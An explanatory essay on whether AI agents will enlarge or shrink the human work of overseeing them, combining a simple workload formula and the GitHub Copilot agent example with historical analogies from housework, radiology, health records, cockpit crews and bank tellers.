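# Will AI agents shrink or swell the human workload of overseeing them?

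## What is the work of overseeing an AI agent, and how can it be measured?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line, a booking system or a folder of program files, to carry out a task of many steps with little human input. The tools let it change things in the world, whereas a simple chatbot only writes text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, defines agents more briefly as "systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight". Limited supervision is therefore part of what makes a system an agent, and much of what buyers pay for. Oversight is the work that people must still do, which is to instruct the agent, watch it, check and correct its work, and take responsibility for what it does, including any mistakes they miss.

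It is an open question whether overseeing AI agents will take more or less human time as agents spread, and people who argue about it often measure different things. Some count the minutes spent on a single task, some count the hours spent in a working week, and others count the mistakes that go undetected.

### A bug handed to a coding agent

GitHub, a website where software teams keep and discuss their code, offers an agent named Copilot cloud agent. Suppose that an online shop prints the wrong date on its invoices. A developer at the shop opens the bug report on GitHub and assigns it to Copilot. According to *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, a training page from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the agent adds an eyes emoji to the report to acknowledge it, creates a separate branch of the code to work on, and opens a draft pull request, which is a proposed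 change that someone can accept or reject. It then changes the code, posting status messages as it works, and asks the developer for a review when it finishes. A session can last up to 59 minutes, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, and the developer can do something else during that time.

The developer then has to review the agent's pull request. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* advises checking it as thoroughly as any other contribution. By default, the project's automatic workflows, which may run its tests, do not start on the agent's changes until a person clicks a button to allow them. Those workflows can have access to sensitive secrets, so GitHub tells the developer to inspect the changes before clicking. If the date is still wrong, the developer can write a comment that sends the agent back to work, or correct the code by hand. If the project requires approvals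 before a change goes in, the approval of the developer who delegated the bug does not count toward the required number, so a colleague has to approve it too, and the fix takes the attention of two people who did not write it.

### The kinds of oversight

This example, like most others, involves six kinds of work: writing instructions, approving steps, watching the agent as it works, reviewing the result, repairing it and taking responsibility for it.

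Instructing an agent involves more than writing the request. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, sort software developers' oversight work into four forms, two of which come before the agent starts the task. In a priori control, a developer sets standing limits, such as a list of things the agent may never delete, or maintains a file that explains the project to any agent that works on it. In co-planning, the developer and agent draft a plan together and divide the task into small parts, and sometimes the developer writes the few crucial lines as a model for the rest. They concede that some of this looks like ordinary good engineering. That makes it hard to count as oversight, since a team might have written the same plan for a human colleague.

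Approving steps means the agent pauses before an action and a person allows or refuses it. Many agents offer auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking permission for each step. As chains of action grow longer, approving every action becomes impossible, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead recommends human decisions at points chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that a checkpoint records consent too late if it comes after a payment is made or a message is sent.

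Watching live means following the agent's log while it works and stopping it when it goes wrong. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), this is difficult because an agent produces intermediate steps faster than a person can meaningfully read them, and that person is usually also the user, who delegated the job to do something else.

Review means checking finished work before accepting it. A reviewer may check pieces one at a time or in batches, and may read every line or rely on test results. Repair follows when the reviewer or a customer finds a fault. A developer can fix the code by hand or tell the agent to fix it, but the agent's fix needs another review because the agent may have changed other parts of the code. Outside software, repair can mean reinstating a cancelled booking or apologising for a message the agent should not have sent.

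Answering for the result is the least visible kind of oversight work. An agent often affects people who don't use it. Shi and DiFranzo describe a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel; somebody has to keep the evidence, hear that passenger's complaint and compensate for the loss. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to stop them and to disregard, override or reverse their output, which assumes that such people exist and have time to do this. Responsibility is hard to measure in hours, because signing off a change takes a second but the liability can last for years.

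### Counting the hours

The oversight workload is the total of human hours spent on oversight in a given period. For review and repair, where most of the counting difficulties lie, a short identity holds:

H = N × (s × v + k)

H is the number of hours, and N is the number of pieces of agent work, such as pull requests, in the period. Coverage, s, is the share of those pieces that a person reviews. v is the number of hours one review takes, and k is the average repair time per piece, including pieces that need no repair.

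If two colleagues each spend 15 minutes reviewing the same pull request, v is half an hour, and if the agent's correction makes them read it again, v includes that time too. Repair time includes fixing faults found months after someone accepted the work. The identity leaves out time spent instructing, approving and watching. Any of that time that recurs with every task would go inside the bracket as another term. A standing file of instructions is different because a team writes it once, so the time it takes per piece falls as the number of pieces rises, though somebody has to keep it up to date.

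Suppose a team's agents produce 20 pieces of work a week. The team spends 30 minutes reviewing each one, and nothing needs repair, so k = 0. A year later the agents produce 100 pieces a week, and the team reviews half of them for 20 minutes each.

| | First week | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of agent work (N) | 20 | 100 |
| Coverage (s) | 100% | 50% |
| Time per review (v) | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
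| Total oversight (H) | 10 hours | 16.7 hours |
| Oversight per piece (H ÷ N) | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Pieces that nobody reviewed | 0 | 50 |

Oversight time per piece has fallen to a third of what it was, but volume has grown fivefold, so the total has risen by two thirds, even though half the output goes unchecked. The total would have fallen only if the average had dropped below six minutes a piece. Repair, at an average of three minutes a piece, brings the totals to 11 hours in the earlier week and 21.7 hours in the later one.

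This team's oversight per task has fallen by two thirds, but its total oversight has not fallen. A manager could accurately say that the team has cut its supervision or that it is overwhelmed by supervision, depending on which measure they used.

The hours spent on oversight, H, don't show whether it still catches errors. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one piece in ten contains a serious fault and that reviewers find every fault in the pieces they read. In the first week there are two faults and the team catches both. A year later there are ten, and on average five go through because the team reads only half the pieces. If the shorter reviews also miss one fault in five, six go through. A team that stopped reviewing altogether would cut its review hours to zero, so a shrinking workload is good news only if the checking still works. A growing workload may be worthwhile. This team gets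 five times the output for two thirds more oversight, and it may be satisfied with that if the unread half consists of harmless changes.

Organisations do not usually record the quantities they would need to answer these questions. N is easy to count for the Copilot agent, which opens exactly one pull request for each task. The measures GitHub lists for administrators include the number of pull requests the agent created, the number merged (accepted into the project) and the median time to merge, but not the hours of human review. Time to merge is calendar time, so it includes lunch, meetings and weekends. An approval also looks the same in the record whether the reviewer read for half an hour or ten seconds, so a count of approvals overstates coverage to an unknown degree. Repair hours tend not to be counted separately from general bug fixing.

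### Two opposed expectations

The workload must be compared with oversight capacity (C), the hours of competent human attention available for oversight. Competence limits capacity as much as time does, since a colleague who does not know the invoicing code adds little to the review of a change to it. If nothing needs repair, the highest coverage a team can reach is C ÷ (N × v), up to 100%. A team with 10 hours and 100 pieces to check can cover a fifth of them at 30 minutes a review. To check every piece, it must cut reviews to six minutes each, find more reviewers, or let the work queue.

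The person overseeing agents also has to be available when the agents need them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that work for the same person and have both paused to ask a question. One is building a sales report and asks which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout and asks whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. In the paper's model, the person has some probability of being free in any given period and answers at most one question at a time. If that probability is one in four, the first question waits four periods on average and the second waits eight. The model also counts the burden of being interrupted separately from the burden of answering, which seems right, because even a ten-second question can break a train of thought. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for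 Computer Science* (2026) treats supervising many agents as a problem of allocating scarce attention, with rules for when an agent should stop and ask.

Some people expect agents to ease this shortage. GitHub says its agent lets developers spend less time on routine bugs and more on complex or interesting work. They could use some of the time saved for checking. Suppose the team in the example used to spend three hours fixing each of its 20 bugs by hand, or 60 hours in all. Once agents write the fixes, those 60 hours are free. Reviewing 100 pieces for a full 30 minutes each takes 50 hours, so the team could check everything and have ten hours left over.

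The hours that agents save may not go to oversight. That would require leaving those hours with people who can review the agents' work, and an employer may prefer to cut staff or fill the time with new projects. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that effective oversight can be expensive and can undermine an agent's main attraction, its ability to work alone. A firm that bought agents to save hours therefore has a reason not to spend the saved time overseeing them.

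The opposite expectation is that agents will produce more work than people can review. GitHub's page also recommends the agent for tasks that a team would otherwise lack the resources to start, and each of these adds to N. How far cheaper work raises the volume is a question of economics. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the state in which agents act faster and on a larger scale than their overseers can follow. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on the same worry. In their theory, the cost of having a machine do a task falls with the price of computing, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which are in fixed supply in any week. The gap between what agents can do and what people can check therefore widens, and firms have a private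 incentive to use unverified work.

Catalini and colleagues do not think this outcome is inevitable. Better tools could condense an agent's behaviour into signals that an expert can take in quickly, which would lower v, and faster training could produce more experts, which would raise C. A team can review everything as long as N × v stays within C. People who expect the oversight workload to shrink and those who expect it to swell can both accept this, but they disagree about how fast N will grow relative to efforts to shorten reviews and find reviewers.

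## Did household machines reduce housework?

A chore can take less time each time it is done and still fill as much of the week if people do it more often. The best-studied example is American housework in the twentieth century. Between 1900 and 1950, most American homes gained electricity, running water and a growing number of appliances, and by 1960 few housewives still had to carry water, haul wood or beat rugs. Scholars have argued since the 1970s about whether these changes shortened housewives' working week.

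### Fifty-two hours, twice

The sociologist Joann Vanek started the argument with *Time Spent in Housework* (Scientific American, 1974). She reported that women with paid jobs spent less time on housework than women had fifty years earlier, while women without paid jobs spent as much.

Her early evidence came from studies funded under the Purnell Act of 1925, in which more than 3,000 housewives, most of them on farms, wrote down what they did around the clock for a week. The economist Valerie Ramey explains in *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century* (2008) why such diaries are better evidence than people's estimates of how long they usually spend on a chore. In several studies that asked for such estimates, people's answers for all their activities added up to between 187 and 250 hours a week, more than the 168 hours available.

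Vanek compared twelve of these early studies with a national diary survey from 1965. Housewives in the early studies averaged about 52 hours of housework a week, with little difference between farms and towns. Ramey calculated that the average was still about 52 hours in 1965.

Vanek also noticed, as several of the original researchers had, that women with electricity, plumbing and appliances worked as long as women without them. A 1943 study of small towns in Mississippi, which Ramey cites, found that black and white homemakers both spent around 53 hours a week on housework, although most of the black families had no water supply in the house. Running water may still have saved effort. Poorer families had smaller homes and fewer clothes, and some went without the cleanliness that richer families could afford, so the same hours probably produced less.

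Some economists believed instead that housework had fallen sharply. Stanley Lebergott estimated that housewives did about 42 fewer hours a week in 1966 than in 1900, and others repeated his figures. Ramey checked his sources and found that he had counted the work of everyone in the household as the housewife's own. One source was a dissertation on 60 Pennsylvania families, in which the average housewife worked 56 hours a week at home and relatives and hired help added another 46. The other was a hypothetical example by the social activist Charlotte Perkins Gilman, who had conducted no study.

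The weekly total stayed level while its parts changed a good deal, as Ramey's comparison of housewives in Oregon towns with the 1965 national sample makes clear:

| Hours per week | Town housewives, 1920s | Housewives, 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing food | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| Care of house and grounds | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| Care of clothing | 11.5 | 6.9 |
| Care of children and adults | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| Shopping, management, travel, other | 4.4 | 10.4 |
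| Total | 52.4 | 51.8 |

The women of 1965 spent eight fewer hours on food and clothing, but more than seven of those hours went to shopping, errands, household management and looking after people.

### What happened to the laundry

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan gave the best-known explanation in her book *More Work for Mother* (1983), and she sets it out briefly in *Less Work For Mother?* in Invention & Technology. She points out that labour consists of both energy and time, and that a machine can save one without saving the other, with laundry as her clearest example.

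Before the electric washer, someone had to fill the tub by hand, rub each piece against a washboard, wring it and hang it up. Washing took Monday and ironing often took Tuesday. Many households hired a laundress for this work, including some very poor ones in which the mother was disabled or worked full time in a field or factory. Others sent their washing to a commercial steam laundry, and by the 1920s nearly every urban neighbourhood had one.

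Electric washers spread quickly, and by 1941 just over half of American households owned one or could use one in their building. A family paid for a machine once but paid a laundress every week, and the housewife's labour cost no money. So families stopped hiring laundresses and using laundries, and the housewife took over the work. She spent more hours on laundry than before, even if the machine did the wash in far less time than the laundress had needed.

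Families that had always done their own washing began to wash more. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt now needed washing and ironing. Housewives used to move the top sheet to the bottom of the bed each week and wash only one; now they changed both. Teenagers put on clean underwear every day instead of every week. In the early 1960s no-iron fabrics added to the load again, because families could now wash at home the shirts and sheets they used to send out.

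Cowan writes that by the 1980s the average housewife was washing about ten times as much laundry by weight as her mother had. Yet time spent on laundry rose only from 5.8 hours a week in 1925 to 6.2 in 1964. The dates do not quite match, but if the hours stayed near six while the load grew tenfold, each pound of laundry took about a tenth as long as before.

These figures seem to clash with the table above, where time spent on the care of clothing fell by more than four hours. The likely reason is that Ramey's category also includes sewing and mending. If laundry time held steady, most of the drop must have come from needlework, which families could give up once they bought ready-made clothes. Buying clothes would then have saved housewives more time than the washing machine did.

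Hired help mostly disappeared from the rest of the house as well. There were about 99 servants per thousand American households in 1900 and 58 in 1920. Ramey estimates that servants worked eight hours a week for the average household in 1900 and one hour by 1950. Appliances were not the only cause. The immigration laws of the 1920s cut off the main supply of maids, and some families must have bought a vacuum cleaner because they could no longer find a maid. Either way, wives in better-off homes now used machines to do work that servants had done by hand.

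The car brought housewives new work. Grocers, bakers and icemen used to deliver, and doctors used to visit. These services dwindled as more women learned to drive, especially once the Depression pushed businesses to cut costs, and housewives had to fetch the goods and drive patients to the doctor. Gershuny (1997), in *Time for the family*, describes a similar change later in Britain, where large self-service stores on the edge of town replaced local shops that had served and delivered, which lowered retailers' costs and took more of shoppers' time. Retailers' wage bills fell partly because customers now did some of the work unpaid.

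Cowan's account is strongest on who did the work, because the decline of servants and laundresses is well documented. It is weaker on whether appliances raised standards of cleanliness. Appliances and cleaner homes spread at the same time, but Daminger observes in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery* that nobody seems to have proved that one caused the other. Families were also getting richer and moving into bigger houses, and they might have wanted cleaner homes anyway.

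### Germs and the value of a clean house

The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2000) argues in *Why was there more Work for Mother?* that people also cleaned more because they had learned that dirt could kill their children.

Mokyr treats housework as something a family does partly for its health, and the amount it does depends on how much good it thinks the work will do. With a single kind of housework, and leaving out the things a family buys, his model comes down to this:

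perceived health = E + (A − e) × F(L)

E is the part of the family's surroundings that it cannot control. L is hours of housework, and F(L) is the health those hours produce according to the best science of the day. A measures how fully that science captures the real effect, and e measures how far the family's beliefs lag behind the science. The housewife works until another hour of cleaning seems worth no more to her than another hour of leisure. If A − e is near zero, illness seems to her a matter of fate that scrubbing the floor cannot prevent. As A − e rises, an hour of scrubbing seems to protect the family more, so she scrubs more.

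Three changes in knowledge raised A. In the mid-nineteenth century, statisticians linked filth to disease. Germ theory followed, and between 1880 and 1900 researchers identified about one disease-causing organism a year. Later, the discovery of vitamins linked cooking to health, as germ theory had linked cleaning to health. This knowledge affected housework only once families believed it, so much of Mokyr's paper is about persuasion, which lowered e. One British ladies' association handed out 1.5 million tracts on health between 1857 and 1881. Schools taught girls domestic science. In 1927, American soap makers set up a Cleanliness Institute, which supplied schools with storybooks, pamphlets and free soap.

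The campaign may have led people to overestimate how much housework improved their health. A value of A − e above one represents this overestimate. Mokyr cites the widespread belief that household dust carried dangerous germs, and the homemakers who tried to sterilise their pots and pans when washing them would have been enough.

Fear of infection also helps explain why families did not pay someone else. It is hard to check how carefully a stranger has washed the sheets, and some advisers warned that commercial laundries might spread contamination. If a mistake could kill a child, the mother might well prefer to do the job herself. Her labour was also free, as Cowan points out, and both reasons could have influenced the same family.

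The two accounts differ on the machine's role. In Cowan's, the washer makes each clean shirt easier to produce, so the family wants more of them. In Mokyr's, the family would have wanted more clean shirts anyway, and without the washer the housewife might have worked even longer. The timing gives Mokyr some support, because the campaign against germs was well under way before electric washers reached many homes. Antibiotics made infection less frightening after the Second World War, which fits with the fall in housework, though that fall came some twenty years later.

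But Mokyr cannot measure what housewives believed, or how much an extra hour of cleaning protected anyone. He notes that by Vanek's count women with jobs did 26 hours of housework a week and women without jobs did 55, with no known harm to the health of the employed women's families. That suggests many of the extra hours did little for health by then, but Mokyr accepts that it proves nothing about the years before 1945. The diaries can't be used to decide between him and Cowan either, because they give the hours of work but not how clean the house was afterwards.

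### Counting everyone's hours

A simpler objection to Vanek's work was that her diarists were not typical. She had compared mostly rural women in the 1920s with a national sample in 1965, without adjusting for the difference. One economist also suspected that the busiest women had been too busy to keep a diary. Ramey answers that busy people are generally the most likely to respond to time-use surveys. She recalculated the early figures to address the rest of the objection.

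She began with tables from Maud Wilson's 1920s study of Oregon housewives and used regression to estimate how much each of several factors contributed to their hours of housework. A woman who had been to high school and had no children did about 44 hours a week. Each child added nearly 2 hours. If the youngest was under one, that added another 17 hours, and if the youngest was between one and five, it added another 7. Women who had never attended high school did 6 hours more than those who had. Whether a home had electricity and plumbing made no detectable difference.

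Ramey then applied these numbers to the census. In 1900 the average married woman without a job had 1.94 children at home. The youngest child was a baby for 13% of these women and between one and five for 31%, and about 95% of the women had not gone beyond elementary school. That gives an estimate of 58 hours of housework a week. By 1960 married women without jobs had fewer children and two thirds had gone beyond elementary school, which lowers the estimate to 52.5 hours.

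The fall of more than five hours comes entirely from smaller families and longer schooling, because Ramey used the same formula for every year and it did not account for machines. That would be a serious weakness on its own, but she checked the formula in two ways. The 1965 survey, which used diaries from a national sample, found 51.8 hours, close to her estimate for 1960. She also fitted a formula to the 1965 diaries and used it to predict the hours of Wilson's housewives in the 1920s. It predicted 51.8 hours, and they had recorded 52.7. Women with similar families and schooling worked about as long in 1965 as in the 1920s, so Vanek was roughly right about housewives.

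Housewives, however, made up only about a fifth of the population in the 1920s. Ramey also estimated the hours of everyone else, from women with jobs to schoolchildren, and the answer then depends on whose hours one counts:

| Average hours of housework per week | 1900 | 1965 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married women without jobs, aged 18–64 | 58.0 | 51.8 | 44.6 |
| All women aged 18–64 | 46.8 | 40.9 | 29.3 |
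| All men aged 18–64 | 3.9 | 11.2 | 16.8 |
| All adults aged 18–64 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 23.2 |
| Everyone, including children | 16.4 | 18.4 | 18.5 |

Women of working age did about 6 hours less housework a week in 1965 than in 1900, and by 2005 they had cut nearly 12 more. Their average fell more than housewives' did because many more of them took jobs, and women with jobs do less housework. Men's weekly hours rose by 13, offsetting most of the women's reduction.

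Housework increased among women with jobs, from about 14 hours a week in 1900 to 25 in 2005. Most working women in 1900 were single and lived with relatives or in boarding houses, where a mother or landlady did the cooking and cleaning. Later generations of working women were more likely to run their own homes.

The rise in the last row has more to do with birth rates than with how much housework adults did. Working-age adults did slightly less in 2005 than in 1900, yet the average for the whole population rose by two hours. Children do only about four hours a week, and their share of the population fell from 40% to 25%, so adults made up a larger share. Hours of housework per household fell by 38% over the century, while the number of people per household fell by 44%.

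Ramey acknowledges that some of this evidence is weak. The early figures for men come from a handful of studies, some of which relied on wives to track their husbands' time, and she had to assume that men in 1900 did as much housework as men in the 1920s. If they did twice as much, the 1900 average for working-age adults would rise by 1.4 hours. Changing her other doubtful assumptions too, except those about housewives, would bring the increase to 2.6 hours. Housework would then have fallen by about four hours per adult over the century, still a modest drop given how much household technology changed.

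### The savings that came late

Most of the later fall in women's housework happened between 1965 and 1975, when the average for all working-age women dropped by nine hours a week. Housewives did seven hours less even after Ramey adjusted for changes in their families and schooling. Laundry and clothing accounted for three of those hours and cooking and clearing up for two, while time spent on children did not change.

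Ramey wonders whether frozen dinners, dishwashers and polyester saved more time than washing machines and vacuum cleaners had, but she also mentions the contraceptive pill and the women's movement, and leaves the question open. Cowan says no-iron fabrics such as polyester enlarged the household wash, but a few years later they may have helped shorten it.

Gershuny and Harms (2016) challenge Vanek most directly, in *Housework now takes much less time*. They recovered many of the original diaries from the US National Archives and traced more than nine in ten of the women in the census, so they could analyse data on individual women, whereas Vanek and Ramey had to rely on published tables. They compared these women with later rural women over 85 years and found that time spent cooking and cleaning kept falling, and that increases in childcare and shopping only partly offset the decline. Most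 of the change came from how women behaved rather than from smaller families or more paid work, and Gershuny and Harms attribute part of it to labour-saving technology.

That is better evidence than Ramey had on why hours changed, though it covers only rural women. The two studies disagree less about total hours than their titles suggest. The 85 years include the steep fall after 1965, which Ramey also finds, and both studies show less time going to cooking and clothes and more to childcare and shopping. They disagree mainly about how much the machines contributed to these changes.

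Some housework time eventually became free time. According to *45-Year Trends in Women's Use of Time and Household Management Energy Expenditure*, American women's household work fell by about 12 hours a week between 1965 and 2010, while their time on television and other screens rose by about 8. Gershuny found that British women's daily cooking time fell from 117 minutes in 1961 to 65 by the mid-1990s. But parents roughly doubled their time on childcare, and mothers with full-time jobs in 1995 spent more time on it than mothers without jobs had in 1961.

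In economic theory, household machines can either add work or remove it. In Ramey's simple model, a household combines appliances with its own labour to produce meals and clean clothes, and divides the rest of its time between paid work and leisure. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily machines can replace human effort. When appliances get cheaper, paid hours rise relative to housework if σ is above 1, stay in the same proportion if it is exactly 1, and fall relative to housework if it is below 1. Ramey's rough estimate of σ is 0.8, which she regards as only suggestive. American housework is good evidence that people can absorb the time machines save for forty years, and that the work may pass to someone who did not do it before, but the fall in housework after 1965 shows that machines do not always make more work.

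Like washing machines, AI agents make a task quicker but don't determine how many tasks people will want done or who will do the remaining work. In *Revisiting More Work for Mother*, Theunissen argues from early data that generative AI also creates more work for some people and not for others. The comparison is weaker for oversight. A housewife could see at a glance whether a shirt was clean, but an expert may need an hour to find a fault in an agent's code. The housewife's time also cost her family no money, while an employer pays for every hour of review and so has a reason to cut it.

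## When other technologies arrived, did the work of checking and supervising grow?

Reading medical scans resembles overseeing an AI agent more closely than housework does. In both, a machine produces the output quickly, and an expert has to look at it before anyone relies on it and is responsible for anything they miss. Hospitals, clinics, airlines and banks all automated parts of their work in the twentieth century, and the remaining human work grew in some and shrank in others.

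### Ten times as many images

CT and MRI scanners show the body as a series of thin slices. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret these images, used to view them on film. In the late 1990s hospitals began installing systems that store the images and display them on a screen. According to *Increased Cross-sectional Imaging Workload for the Radiologist* (Singh, Aviv and colleagues, 2012), these systems arguably made radiologists more efficient at first, before the scanners improved.

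McDonald, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Changes in Utilization and Technological Advancements of Cross-Sectional Imaging*, counted every CT and MRI exam at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital, from 1999 to 2010. The 1.5 million exams contained 539 million images. To find each radiologist's share, they divided the yearly totals by the number of daily reading assignments, assuming 255 eight-hour working days a year. Dividing their figures gives the images per exam and seconds per image below.

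| | 1999 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Exams per year | 84,409 | 147,336 |
| Images per year | 9.3 million | 94.3 million |
| Images per exam | 110 | 640 |
| Images per minute for each radiologist | 2.9 | 16.1 |
| Seconds per image | 21 | 3.7 |

The number of exams rose by three quarters while the number per reading assignment barely changed, so the hospital must have added reading days about as fast as it added exams. In the identity H = N × (s × v + k), total hours (H) therefore rose whether N counts exams or images. If N counts exams, review time per exam (v) stayed level and H rose with N. If N counts images, N rose tenfold and review time per image (v) fell by more than four fifths.

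The seconds per image are estimates based on work schedules, because nobody timed the radiologists. Radiologists also scroll through slices as a stack rather than judging each one separately, so 3.7 seconds is less alarming than it sounds. McDonald and colleagues worried that tired radiologists would miss more, but did not measure errors. Finer slices can also reveal disease that coarser ones hide, so some of the extra reading improved care.

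Growth was similar at other hospitals. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites British data in which the number of images per CT exam rose by 49% to 75% in three years, depending on the body part. *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* (Bruls and Kwee, 2020) found that the on-call workload at a Dutch general hospital, measured in standard units that weight each type of exam, quadrupled between 2006 and 2020. *Workload and diagnostic yield of acute neuroradiology scans during on-call hours* points out that such units ignore the number of slices per scan, so the true increase may have been larger.

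### Doctors at their keyboards

Electronic health records are the usual example of office technology that made more work for professionals. The best-known measurements come from *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (Sinsky and colleagues, 2016). Observers followed 57 American doctors in four specialties for 430 hours in total. During the office day, the doctors spent 27% of their time face to face with patients and 49% on electronic records and other desk work. The 21 doctors who also kept after-hours diaries reported another one or two hours of work each night, mostly on the records.

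These figures show that desk work was a heavy load in 2016, but not whether computers made it heavier. The study has no comparison with the years when doctors wrote on paper, which also took time. The practices volunteered and may not have been typical. Only some desk work, such as looking over test results, counts as checking.

There is still good reason to suspect that electronic records added work. A clinic, insurer or regulator can easily add a question to an electronic form, and the doctor then has to answer it for every patient. The system can also send doctors results and messages that a clerk might once have sorted first. As with laundry after the electric washer, some of the work may have moved from one person to another.

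### From three people in the cockpit to two

In the mid-twentieth century, many large airliners carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots. The engineer's job was to oversee the machinery, watching the engines, fuel and other systems from a separate panel. Aircraft makers eventually designed cockpits that did not need a flight engineer.

A 1948 American rule required a flight engineer on any transport aircraft certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dropped that rule for newer aircraft and asked manufacturers to show that the crew they proposed could handle the work. The same year it certified the DC-9, a short-haul jet, for a cockpit crew of two. The designers had simplified its systems and put every flight control within reach of either pilot.

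The pilots' union, ALPA, argued for a third person in the cockpit and won one on some airlines' Boeing 737s. The dispute came to a head after August 1980, when the FAA approved a newer model, the DC-9-80, for a crew of two. The union called off a walkout after an agreement that led to a presidential task force (The Christian Science Monitor, *For the record (4)*, 1981). In July 1981, its three members, a former head of the FAA, a NASA pilot and an Air Force general, concluded that two people could fly the aircraft safely and that a third would add nothing to safety (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, 1981).

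Much of their case rested on tests of the aircraft. The flight programme lasted more than 1,000 hours, and the FAA took part in 40% of it. In one part, crews flew a mock airline schedule through busy airspace for three straight days, by day and night, while dealing with equipment failures and a pilot pretending to be incapacitated. The evaluation team agreed unanimously that two people were enough. The FAA also judged that ten design changes had reduced the crew's workload compared with the previous model, and nine of the ten had eliminated a task. Scanners that take finer slices, by contrast, give radiologists more to look at.

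The task force also compared the accident records of two-person and three-person crews. Jets with two-person crews had made more than 19 million departures since the mid-1960s. Investigators had linked 74 of the 230 accidents on American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980 to the crew. Two-person crews had fewer of these accidents than three-person crews per million departures (1.46 versus 1.73) but more per million flight hours (1.58 versus 0.96). Neither difference was statistically significant.

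McLucas and colleagues concluded from the whole safety record that two-person crews were "at least as safe" as three-person crews, which is slightly more than the record can support. It included only 74 crew-related accidents, so a modest difference could have gone undetected. Some evidence also favoured the union. Two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude more often. When three-person crews reported near collisions that they had seen in time to avoid, the third member had spotted the other aircraft first in 37% of cases. The task force gave these reports little weight because they were voluntary and unverified.

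The unions doubted that the automatic systems were reliable enough. The task force treated that as a separate question from crew size. It said that critical systems needed backups so that one failure would not endanger the aircraft, and that the remedy for an unreliable system was to improve it, not to add a person to watch it. The evidence was weakest on mental workload, for which no accepted measure existed. The manufacturer conceded that its main method, which counted and timed observable tasks, left mental workload out, so that part of the assessment had to rely on the pilots' own judgement.

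ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* now says rigorous tests proved the two-person crew safe, and the union opposes proposals to reduce it to one pilot. Aircraft makers have proposed that one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other sleeps. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) studied this idea for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, using literature reviews, interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments. It could not show that the arrangement would be as safe as current practice. A pilot who has just woken may think poorly for up to 35 minutes, and available sensors are worse than a colleague at noticing that a pilot has fallen ill.

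They also found nothing that could replace the second pilot's check on the first. In one simulated flight, a lone pilot made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to, and nobody corrected it until the other pilot came back. Makers had not disclosed details of some planned systems, so better solutions may exist. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it will recommend the change. Regulators still require a person to check a colleague's decisions, although they have let machines replace the person who watched other machines.

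The move from three-person to two-person cockpit crews cut crew hours per flight by a third. Total crew hours would still have risen if flight hours grew by more than half, and air traffic has grown far more than that since 1981. Removing the flight engineer contributed little to that growth, because the engineer's pay was a small part of the ticket price. Airlines therefore kept the saving on every flight, even though they now employ more pilots than in 1981.

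### Cash machines and the people behind the counter

Bank tellers are the example economists cite most often. Bessen (2015) reports in *Toil and Technology* that cash machines took over withdrawals and deposits, which cut the number of tellers needed at the average urban branch in the United States from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks increased the number of urban branches by 43% to compete for customers.

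At 13 tellers a branch, banks would have needed 54% more branches to keep the same number of tellers at work. Bessen's two figures imply that urban branches had about 7% fewer tellers in total in 2004 than in 1988. The national count rose slightly over a somewhat earlier period, from 500,000 tellers in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002, according to econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015), which draws on Bessen's data. The number of cash machines grew from 60,000 to 352,000 over the same years. The growth in branches offset most or all of the drop in tellers per branch, depending on the years and places counted.

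The tellers who remained handled less cash and spent more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them other services. They did not supervise the machines, so their history is better evidence of how cheaper service can raise volume than of how much checking automation needs.

The growth in branches did not last. Customers who could bank on a phone had less need for a branch. American banks closed a record 3,324 branches in 2020, according to S&P Global, after the pandemic pushed more customers online.

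### Why the outcomes differed

Four factors help explain these outcomes: whether people wanted much more of the output, who decided how much checking was enough, whether anyone could certify that the machine was reliable, and whether the person who ordered the output paid for its review.

| | Medical scans | Health records | Airliner cockpits | Bank tellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was demand nearly satisfied? | No | No | Yes, as each flight needs one crew | No, until customers went online |
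| Who set the standard of checking? | Radiologists and the courts | Clinics, insurers and regulators | A safety regulator | The bank |
| Could anyone certify the machine? | The scanner, but not the diagnosis | The software, but not what doctors enter | Yes | Yes |
| Did whoever ordered the output pay for its review? | Mostly not | Mostly not | Yes | Yes |
| What happened to the human work? | It grew | It probably grew | It fell by a third per flight | It fell per branch, but the total changed little by the early 2000s |

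Unmet demand can increase the total amount of work even when a technology greatly reduces the labour needed for each unit. Bessen notes that power looms cut the labour needed for a yard of cloth by 98% during the nineteenth century, yet the number of factory weavers rose. Output must have grown more than fiftyfold, unless weavers worked much shorter hours. Their remaining work also became more like supervision, because each weaver had to coordinate several looms at once. In this respect, AI agents seem closer to looms and scanners than to cockpits, because most software teams have a long list of jobs nobody has had time to start.

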